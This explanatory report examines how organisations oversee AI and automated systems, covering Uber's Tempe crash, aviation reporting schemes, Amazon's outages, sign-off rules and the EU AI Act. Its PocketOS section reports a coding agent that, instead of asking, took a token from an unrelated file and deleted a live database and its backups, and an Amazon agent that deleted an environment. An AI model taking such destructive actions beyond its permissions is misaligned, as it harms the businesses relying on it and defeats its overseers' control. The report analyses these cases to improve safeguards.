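If Uber had only dismissed Vasquez, the next operator would have sat alone in the same car, with the same software, no automatic braking from Volvo and a camera whose video almost nobody watched. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume that operators generally act in good faith and judge as well as they can with the information they have. That is hard to assume about someone who was watching television at the wheel, but an investigator can hold Vasquez responsible and still ask whether another operator might have done the same. Another operator clearly might have, since Uber's rare checks had already caught 18 others using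 their phones.

Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again and added a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's braking system on and reprogrammed its own system to account for jaywalkers and to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also created a separate safety department. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

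That simulation shows the repair would have prevented the last accident, but it provides little evidence about whether the repair would prevent future ones. By the time of the report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, where few dangerous situations were likely to arise. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that the new oversight of operators "begins to address" the problem.

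### Confidential reporting in aviation

Before the crash, Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of their colleagues, but it also classed phone use as a critical offence, punishable by dismissal. Nobody reported Vasquez. An operator who admitted to looking at a phone could lose the job, but would probably never get caught without admitting it.

Aviation has separated reporting from punishment for 50 years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

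The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme soon afterwards. Pilots had reason to be wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, took over the reports. NASA's analysts remove names and identifying details, look for hazards and send alerts to those who can fix them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

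The scheme has collected well over a million reports, many about mistakes that were recorded nowhere else. The reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to submit them. Nobody can say how many accidents the scheme has prevented either, since aviation adopted many other safety measures in the same decades. Its clearest achievement is that airlines can now learn from another airline's near miss before the same problem causes an accident.

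A deployer could copy the main features by sending reports to someone outside the line of management, promising not to punish honest mistakes, and telling staff what changed because of their reports. Anonymity is harder to protect in a small team. If eight clinicians share a rota, everyone can work out who was on duty, so the hospital would do better to pool reports from several departments before circulating them.

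### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the agent encountered a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token (a digital key) that would let it do this, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds while Crane watched.

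Crane gave a public account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but they did not stop it. At first, the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. Railway, which hosted the database, later restored all the data.

The agent's choice to delete a volume instead of asking was a serious error, but the error caused this much damage only because of how PocketOS and Railway had set things up. Tom's Hardware and daily.dev describe Railway's repairs:

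| What the arrangements allowed | Who controlled it | What Railway changed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could read a file containing a powerful token | PocketOS | Offered agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens |
| The token permitted every action, including deletion | Railway | Began making limited tokens easier to set up |
| Deletion took effect at once, without confirmation | Railway | Made deletions reversible for 48 hours |
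| The backups disappeared with the database | Railway, and PocketOS, which had no recent copy elsewhere | Delayed the deletion of backups too |

Railway's dashboard already had the 48-hour delay, but the agent used an older programming interface that lacked it. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the interface treated the agent's request like any other authenticated one.

On Railway's forum, a reply to sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* suggested that other customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a key in a random file, as Crane had. Crane's title blames the agent, which had "confessed". Both of these short explanations stop at whoever acted last. A language model's confession is also poor evidence, because the model writes it after the action and may not describe what led to it; the log of commands is more reliable.

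There may have been an earlier warning. Apparently about a month before, johanstivenrengifo reported on the forum, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, that Railway's own AI agent had deleted a database while investigating a connection error. The customer marked the thread as solved, and it has no public replies. Railway may have dealt with the problem privately, and the cause may have been different, but other customers could not have learned much from the thread.

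### What AI incident databases leave out

Two public databases list the PocketOS deletion. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page names the agent, the model, the hosting company and the broad token. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports significant data loss, even though Railway recovered the data. Both databases are useful for finding cases, but they depend heavily on press coverage. As a result, they rarely include near misses, and an increase in entries may only mean that journalists have become more interested. They can also repeat journalists' mistakes. One article filed in the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", although April 25 was a Saturday.

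The summaries also contain almost nothing about the person supervising the agent. An investigator would want to know more:

| Missing detail | What it would show about the PocketOS case |
|---|---|
| Workload | Whether Crane was supervising other agents or tasks at the time |
| Earlier overrides | Whether the agent had tried similar deletions before and someone had stopped it |
| Permission settings | Whether the agent needed approval for such a command, and how many requests Crane had already approved that day |
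| Versions and instructions | Which release of Cursor was running, and the exact wording of the safety rules |

Without these details, two incidents can look identical but need opposite fixes. If a developer approved a deletion after seeing 200 harmless requests, the team probably needs fewer approval prompts. If the agent never asked for approval, the team may need to add a prompt.

Reporting rules have similar gaps. Since 2021 a US federal order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The form has a field for the software version, which companies can ask to keep out of the public data, but none for how long the operator had been on shift or how often they had intervened. A report of the Tempe crash on such a form would have left out the change from two operators to one, unless somebody mentioned it in the description.

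Deployers have to save much of this information themselves, and quickly, because logs expire and providers replace models. They also need to distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Hembree (2026) reports that Amazon gives every agent its own identity, so its logs show which agent acted and on whose behalf. Details about staff should go into a confidential record, because few people would report anything if a public database listed each supervisor's workload and past mistakes.

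### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Amazon's retail business had suffered a "trend of incidents" involving AI-assisted changes. It quoted a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

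Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, with two reviewers for every change. Both accounts could be accurate if the stricter reviews applied to all changes to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI. The Financial Times' report that the rule depended on the use of AI would then be wrong or out of date.

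The two largest outages had different causes:

| | March 2 | March 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Wrong delivery times and about 120,000 lost orders | 6.3 million lost orders |
| What the AI did | Amazon's coding assistant, Q, contributed | No known part |
| What the arrangements allowed | Probably an engineer acting on advice that the AI had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, in systems that let the error spread | A change going live without the formal documentation and approval process |
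| What Amazon changed | Updated its internal guidance | Required two reviewers, documentation and automated checks on critical systems (this applied to both outages) |

The March 2 column combines the internal documents with Amazon's description of its one AI-related incident, which it did not date.

Amazon had made a similar argument about a December 2025 outage at its cloud division, when engineers let its Kiro agent make changes and the agent deleted and recreated an environment. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes the company as calling this "user error, not AI error". According to GeekWire, the error was in how someone had configured access controls. But deciding whether to blame the user or the AI doesn't help much in preventing the next outage. This one required an agent that chose a destructive fix, engineers who let it proceed, and permissions that allowed it,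 and Amazon could change any of the three.

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an early version of the document for the March meeting listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion may have had a good reason, such as a correction, but an investigation should keep abandoned explanations along with the reasons for dropping them. Some engineers also told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. Workload figures from before and after the cuts would help settle this, but the company has not published any.

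### Is a sign-off a good repair?

Requiring human sign-off after an accident is attractive because a manager can introduce it the same day and it shows that somebody has acted. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say policymakers fall into "the MABA-MABA trap" when they respond to worries about an algorithm by adding a person, who then brings problems nobody has planned for.

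The simplest test of the sign-off is whether it would have stopped past incidents. It would have done little on March 5, because an approval process already existed and somebody bypassed it. Software that blocks any change without a recorded approval would have worked better. On March 2, a senior engineer might have recognised the bad advice, but only if they knew the wiki was out of date. Correcting the wiki protects everyone who uses it, including those whose reviewer is busy. At PocketOS, the agent's command never went to anyone for approval, but a 48-hour delay on deletions works no matter who deletes the data.

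A second reviewer can also make the first one less careful. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 60% of faulty changes. Two would catch 84% if they worked independently and stayed equally careful. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 40%, together they catch 64%. The company would then be paying for twice as many reviews to raise the catch rate by only four percentage points.

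Another weakness of a rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes is that engineers can avoid it by not mentioning the AI. Applying the rule to critical systems instead, as the 90-day reset reportedly did, removes that temptation. It also means fewer reviews, which matters because senior engineers' time is limited and agents had already made reviews slower in the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

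Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer and vice president at Amazon Security, seems doubtful about human approval. Three months after the outages, he said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to Hembree. He prefers narrow permissions, automated safeguards and complete logs, with a named person responsible for each agent. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI agents and would profit if customers dropped human checks. Still, Brandwine's argument is consistent with what Anthropic's testers did when they faced a dangerous command.

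Still, a sign-off can be a reasonable temporary measure. It slows changes while engineers build something better, and an experienced reviewer may notice hazards that no rule covers yet. Treadwell described Amazon's measures as temporary and promised more durable safeguards alongside them. A deployer that adds a sign-off should give it an end date, limit it to changes that could do serious damage, and decide what will replace it.

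The team should also measure whether the sign-off works. It can mix faulty changes from past incidents in with ordinary ones and count how many the new reviewers catch. Waiting for another outage is much less informative. If severe outages happen twice a year on average, there is about a 61% chance of having none in a 90-day period even if the new rule has no effect. The share of changes that go live without approval is a better measure because the team can track it every week.

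Railway's repair is easier to test. The company can create a dummy database, delete it through the dashboard, the command line and each programming interface, and try to restore it each time. It should include the older interfaces, since one of those lacked the delay, and repeat the test whenever it adds a new way to delete data.

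## Who is responsible for the team's work

Railway can retest its deletion delay whenever it adds an interface, but only if somebody there has that job. "Responsible" can describe the person who has to prevent a failure or the person who answers for it afterwards. In human-AI teams, these are often different people.

### What each party controls

A fair division makes each party answer for what it controls. For the invented scan team, it might look like this:

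| Party | What it controls | Example of a failure it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model, its tests, its updates and what customers learn about it | Hiding a known weakness on post-surgery scans |
| Hospital (the deployer) | Whether to use the AI, for which patients and with how many staff | Using the AI on children when it is approved only for adults |
| Department head | The rota, the protocol, the targets and the measurements | Requiring an hourly check that nobody has time to do |
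| Clinician | Their own reading of a scan, and whether to override or stop the AI | Skipping a check they had time for |

More than one party can be responsible for a missed bleed. Suppose the AI rates a post-surgery scan as routine, and the clinician doesn't reach it because the list has tripled. The department head should answer for the workload. The provider shares the responsibility if it knew the AI was weak on post-surgery scans but told the hospital only its average accuracy.

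### How responsibility gets lost at handover

Knowledge about an AI's limits often gets lost when the people who built or installed the AI hand it over to the people who run it. The provider's engineers may know that the AI is right on only 60% of post-surgery scans, while the sales summary gives its overall accuracy of 91.5%. The department head approves the system based on the summary, the IT staff install it from a technical manual, and the clinicians get a half-hour demonstration. Nobody on the night shift then knows which of the AI's ratings to distrust, even though everyone has done their job.

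*Toward Identifying Role-Aligned AI Governance Needs in Mixed-Trust Environments*, by Shrestha, Harrell and colleagues, describes organisations with separate secure networks, where engineers validate an AI tool on one network and operators use it on another. Security rules can remove notes and audit results during the transfer, so the operators can't see the limitations that the engineers recorded. Leaders then approve continued use based on a summary that omits the engineers' precautions. Each group's evidence looks adequate by itself, but nobody can reconstruct who was accountable for what.

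General guidance does little to prevent this. Shrestha and colleagues cite a review in which only five of 61 studies explicitly addressed who does what, when and how. They also cite an analysis of more than 220 tools for responsible AI, which found that the tools focus strongly on designers and developers and offer little support to deployers and users. When roles are vague, powerful parties can push responsibility onto contractors, users or junior staff. Their paper is a conceptual analysis of a small set of frameworks, so it shows where responsibility could get lost but not how often it does.

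A signature on a handover document shows only that the document arrived. The hospital would learn more by testing the people who receive the system:

| What operators need | How to test that they have it |
|---|---|
| The AI's weak spots | A night-shift clinician can name the scans it most often gets wrong |
| Its approved limits | The system flags a test scan from a patient who is too young |
| A way to stop it | The shift lead stops it during a drill |
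| Someone to call | The provider answers the telephone at 3 a.m. |
| A way to report problems | A test report about a missed bleed reaches the provider's engineers |

The last row is easy to forget because most handovers go in one direction. According to Shrestha and colleagues, governance frameworks give little guidance on how logs and incident reports should get back to engineers and leaders, although both groups make decisions that depend on them.

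### The moral crumple zone

When nobody has settled responsibility in advance, it tends to fall on whoever was nearest to the accident. Elish (2019) analysed several high-profile accidents and their media coverage in *Moral Crumple Zones* to describe how people can take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The nearest human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technological system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

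*Moral crumple zones*, an Observer column, applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in the Uber crash. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a control panel light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close. Operators thought the light meant the valve was shut, but it was stuck open.

The Uber case fits the idea of a crumple zone less neatly, because Vasquez, the only person to face criminal charges, could have watched the road and braked. "Limited control" is a matter of degree, and the idea could also excuse someone who had enough control and didn't use it.

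Shrestha and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight that help separate these cases. An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job, and intentions that fit the system's purpose. Vasquez had the power to intervene and could see the road, but Uber had designed a job in which it was hard to stay attentive and had removed the second person who might have helped. A clinician who never hears about missed bleeds lacks the relevant information through no fault of their own.

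A deployer can apply these conditions before anything goes wrong. If the person assigned to oversee an AI lacks the power or information to do so, the organisation has already created a moral crumple zone, even if it didn't mean to.

### Rules that require human oversight

Laws and company policies can create the same problem on a larger scale. Green, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't. If so, the policies fail to help and also do harm, because they make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer any complaint by saying that an official makes the final decision, and the official can say that the algorithm recommended it.

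Green's claim that people can't oversee AI seems too broad. The clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors with an AI that checked their notes, and radiologists in the Swedish screening trial worked well under a fixed protocol. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which supports Green's claim. Whether oversight works depends on how the task is designed, and few of the rules that require oversight also require anyone to check that it works.

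Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency has to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. Then the public or its representatives review that justification before the agency can adopt the system. This moves the burden of proof from the official overseeing the algorithm to the agency that wants to use it.

Both stages come before launch, which is their main weakness for a team already at work. A reviewer who caught 90% of planted errors in January may catch 60% by December, and the approval would still be based on the January figure. A deployer could fix this by giving each approval an end date and requiring new evidence to renew it.

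Someone also has to oversee the reviewers between approvals. Bara suggests comparing reviewers' work with what they can do unaided, bringing in outside reviewers to audit the checks, and planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Bara admits that teams under pressure may drop these practices first. Putting someone who isn't responsible for the team's output in charge of the practices would make that less likely.

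At the National Academies workshop on AI risk, Missy Cummings argued for government oversight of any AI application that could injure or kill people. Cummings also wanted every organisation that develops or integrates potentially harmful AI to have a chief AI officer who understands the technology and its risks. That could help, but an officer without control over budgets or launch dates could easily end up taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

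### An owner who can't read everything

HAIF, Bara's framework for delegating work to AI, requires every AI output to have a named human owner before it enters a delivery pipeline, goes to another team or informs a decision. The rule applies at every autonomy tier. Bara argues that if a process is accountable instead of a person, nobody has enough incentive to keep the checks good. A named owner also gives investigators a place to start.

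The difficulty is that one person can own far more than they can read. Anthropic's engineers would need more than ten working weeks to read one week of their agents' output. Take a smaller, invented case in which an owner is responsible for 2,000 outputs a week and needs six minutes to check each one:

| Checking rule | Outputs checked | Time needed each week |
|---|---|---|
| Every output (Tier 2) | 2,000 | 200 hours |
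| HAIF's starting sample of 20% (Tier 3) | 400 | 40 hours |
| What the owner can do in eight hours | 80 | 8 hours |

In eight hours, the owner checks 4% of the outputs. If the owner notices 60% of the errors in those, they find 2.4% of all the errors but are still responsible for the rest.

Bara partly addresses this: at higher tiers, the owner can confirm that the monitoring worked instead of reviewing every output. That is a reasonable job for one person, provided they can change the sampling rate, reduce the volume, get more reviewers and stop the AI. An owner who can do none of these takes the blame for failures they can do little to prevent.

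HAIF's usual remedy can make the overload worse. When a team has too little time for checking, any member can demote the task to a lower tier, but moving from Tier 3 to Tier 2 would raise this owner's workload from 40 hours a week to 200. Demotion helps only if the volume of output also falls. Bara says that a team that can't staff the checks should change its plan instead of weakening them. In this case, the AI would have to produce 96% less, because an owner with eight hours a week could fully review only 80 outputs.

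Few managers would accept that. They are more likely to add reviewers, automate some of the checks or settle for a smaller sample. Any of these may be sensible, but whoever decides to keep the volume high should formally accept responsibility for the added risk. The named-owner rule should therefore include a second name, the manager who controls the owner's time and workload.

The rule is even harder to apply when agents delegate to other agents. HAIF deals with one AI per task and doesn't cover such chains. Bara expects that each agent in a chain would need its own tier and a human supervisor, so that responsibility always ends with a person. Nobody has tested whether that person could follow what the chain did.

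### What the EU AI Act requires after launch

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility in law, mainly between providers and deployers. It bans some practices outright and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Three articles matter most for a team at work:

- Article 14 concerns design. The provider must supply a system that people can oversee effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, and stop it with a button or similar procedure. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, in the wording that SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* reproduces.
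- Article 26 concerns use. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that the deployer must monitor the system and, if a risk appears, inform the relevant parties and suspend use.
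- Article 72 concerns the provider's monitoring after sale. The provider must collect and review experience from actual use to find out whether the system needs correcting, and must have a written plan for doing so.

The words "authority" and "support" in Article 26 directly address Elish's concern, because a person who lacks either has little control. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that it is enough. But a chart doesn't show that the person on duty has time to look at the AI's output or permission to switch it off.

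The rule on automation bias is weaker. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. The paper also examines how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. A provider could plausibly meet it with a paragraph in the manual, but a clinician who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong rating at the end of a long shift.

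The Act's definition of a serious incident also leaves out most near misses. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it covers incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. If an emergency doctor's telephone call saves a patient whose scan the AI underrated, the case probably doesn't qualify. The hospital would have to collect such cases for its own use.

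### Which dates apply now

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days before that, postponed most of them:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The general duty on AI literacy, which the 2026 amendment softened |
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the Act, but not Articles 14 and 26 |
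| December 2, 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |

The start date for Article 72 is less clear. The article belongs to a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until the later dates, so its duties probably start then too. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template instead of the binding one originally planned.

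Older systems may stay exempt for longer. If a provider has sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy such a system in 2029, and neither the clinic nor the provider would have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 for it. This gives providers a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even when it needs improvement. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

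The amendment also changed deployers' duty to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy. Deployers must now "take measures to support" AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). One standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, since they mostly gave people more time. A deployer can use that time to measure how well its reviewers perform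 before it legally has to rely on them.

### NIST, ISO and aviation

In the United States, the best-known general guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary and has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, an organisation defines the different human roles in using and overseeing AI. Under Map, it documents how that oversight will work. Measure includes monitoring the system's behaviour in use. Under Manage, the organisation plans for user feedback, overrides, incident response and changes after launch, and assigns responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

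The framework leaves the hardest decisions to the organisation. Shrestha and colleagues point out that it calls for documented thresholds for bypassing or deactivating parts of a system, but that governance guidance rarely settles who accepts the remaining risk, who decides the system is ready or who can suspend it. It also doesn't specify what evidence leaders should see before they decide. This flexibility lets a bank and a hospital use the same document, but a company can adopt it without authorising anyone to stop the AI at night.

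NIST's Generative AI Profile, added in 2024, applies the framework to systems such as language models. It lists automation bias and over-reliance among the risks of combining people with AI. The profile addresses the problem more directly than the original framework did, but it is also voluntary and does not require any measure of reliance.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and routines for handling AI. Top management has to assign responsibilities and review the system at planned intervals. The organisation decides what to monitor, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside body can certify the system, which makes the standard useful to customers choosing a supplier. But because the certificate covers only the management system, a company that never chose to measure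 how many AI errors its reviewers miss could hold one even if they miss most of them.

Aviation has an older and stricter model, the safety management system. Airlines have to identify hazards, control the risks, check that the controls still work, and train and inform their staff. The system also includes management of change and a way for employees to report hazards. US rules also require an accountable executive, who has final authority over operations and controls the money and staff needed to run them safely.

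The named-owner rule can work in this form because the person who answers for safety also has the power to improve it. The accountable executive doesn't inspect every aircraft, just as HAIF's owner doesn't read every output, but can pay for more mechanics or cancel flights. Decades of accidents and a powerful regulator helped aviation reach this arrangement, and most companies that use AI have neither.

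### Four questions for each system of rules

The four sets of rules look fairly similar until one asks who has to do what:

| | Who must monitor? | What must they monitor? | Who may stop the system? | Must anyone measure reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | The provider and the deployer | Performance, risks and serious incidents | The assigned overseer, and the deployer must suspend use if a risk appears | No, but overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
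| NIST framework (voluntary) | Whoever the organisation names | Behaviour in use, user feedback and incidents | Whoever the organisation names | No, though the 2024 profile lists over-reliance as a risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | The organisation, with reviews by top management | What the organisation decides is necessary | Whoever the organisation names | Only if the organisation decides to |
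| Aviation safety management | The airline, under an accountable executive | Hazards, and whether the controls on them work | The accountable executive, for the whole operation | Not as a separate requirement |

The biggest gap is in the last column, because a deployer could satisfy any of these rules without knowing how often its staff accept wrong output. Aviation comes closest to closing it. An airline that treats pilots' responses to alarms as a safety control has to check that the control works, and flight data can show whether crews followed a collision alarm.

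Legislators have reasons not to write a reliance measure into law yet, because researchers disagree about definitions, the right answer is often unknown, and staff can learn to game a fixed target. Even without a perfect measure, a law can require organisations to test their reviewers, as the EU's minimum detection rate for airport screeners shows. A similar rule for high-risk AI could require deployers to plant errors regularly and report the results, and let each sector set the pass mark.

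### What a board should see each quarter

A board can't supervise an AI from one quarter to the next, and it shouldn't try. Its job is to check that somebody else can, and to provide the money and authority they need. For the scan team, a useful report could fit on one page:

| Measure | This quarter (invented figures) | What the board might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Time for checking | The protocol needs 60 hours a week, and staff have 45 | Pay for 15 more hours, or use the AI on fewer scans |
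| Planted bleeds caught | 83 of 104, down from 94 of 104 | Ask what changed, and require a new test within a month |
| The AI's accuracy by type of scan | 95% on ordinary scans and 60% on post-surgery scans | Take post-surgery scans off the routine list |
| Clinicians' accuracy without the AI | 85%, unchanged | Keep the current amount of practice |
| Changes | One new AI version, and one fewer clinician at night | Ask who tested the two changes together |
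| Near misses reported | 3, down from 11 | Find out whether staff have stopped reporting |
| Time to stop the AI in a drill | 4 minutes by day and 50 at night | Give the night shift lead the access they lack |
| Repairs after incidents | 5 promised, 3 tested | Set a date for the other 2 |

The drop in the share of planted bleeds that clinicians caught deserves attention, since one that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if their real catch rate had stayed the same. The report should also include the range, because 83 of 104 is compatible with a true rate from 71% to 86%.

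The fall in near misses could mean that fewer happened or that fewer were reported. A speaker at the National Academies workshop warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents. If a board praises the department for having only three near misses, staff may report none next quarter, even if some occur.

El Arab and colleagues found few standard thresholds for clinical AI, so the board also has to set its own limits for action. For example, it can decide in advance that the hospital should suspend the AI if the catch rate falls to 70%, and let the department head do this without waiting for the next meeting.

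Whoever compiles the report should have no stake in its results. If the department head chooses the planted scans, counts the misses and writes the summary, the board is relying on the person with the most to lose from a bad result. An internal audit team could run the tests instead, or two departments could test each other.

A large organisation may have hundreds of uses of AI, too many for the board to read a page on each. The board could see full reports for the few where an error could kill someone or ruin the business, and only the breached limits for the rest. It should also see every case in which a manager refused an owner's request for more checking time or a lower volume, with the manager's name and reasons, because otherwise an investigator may later find only the owner's name on the output.
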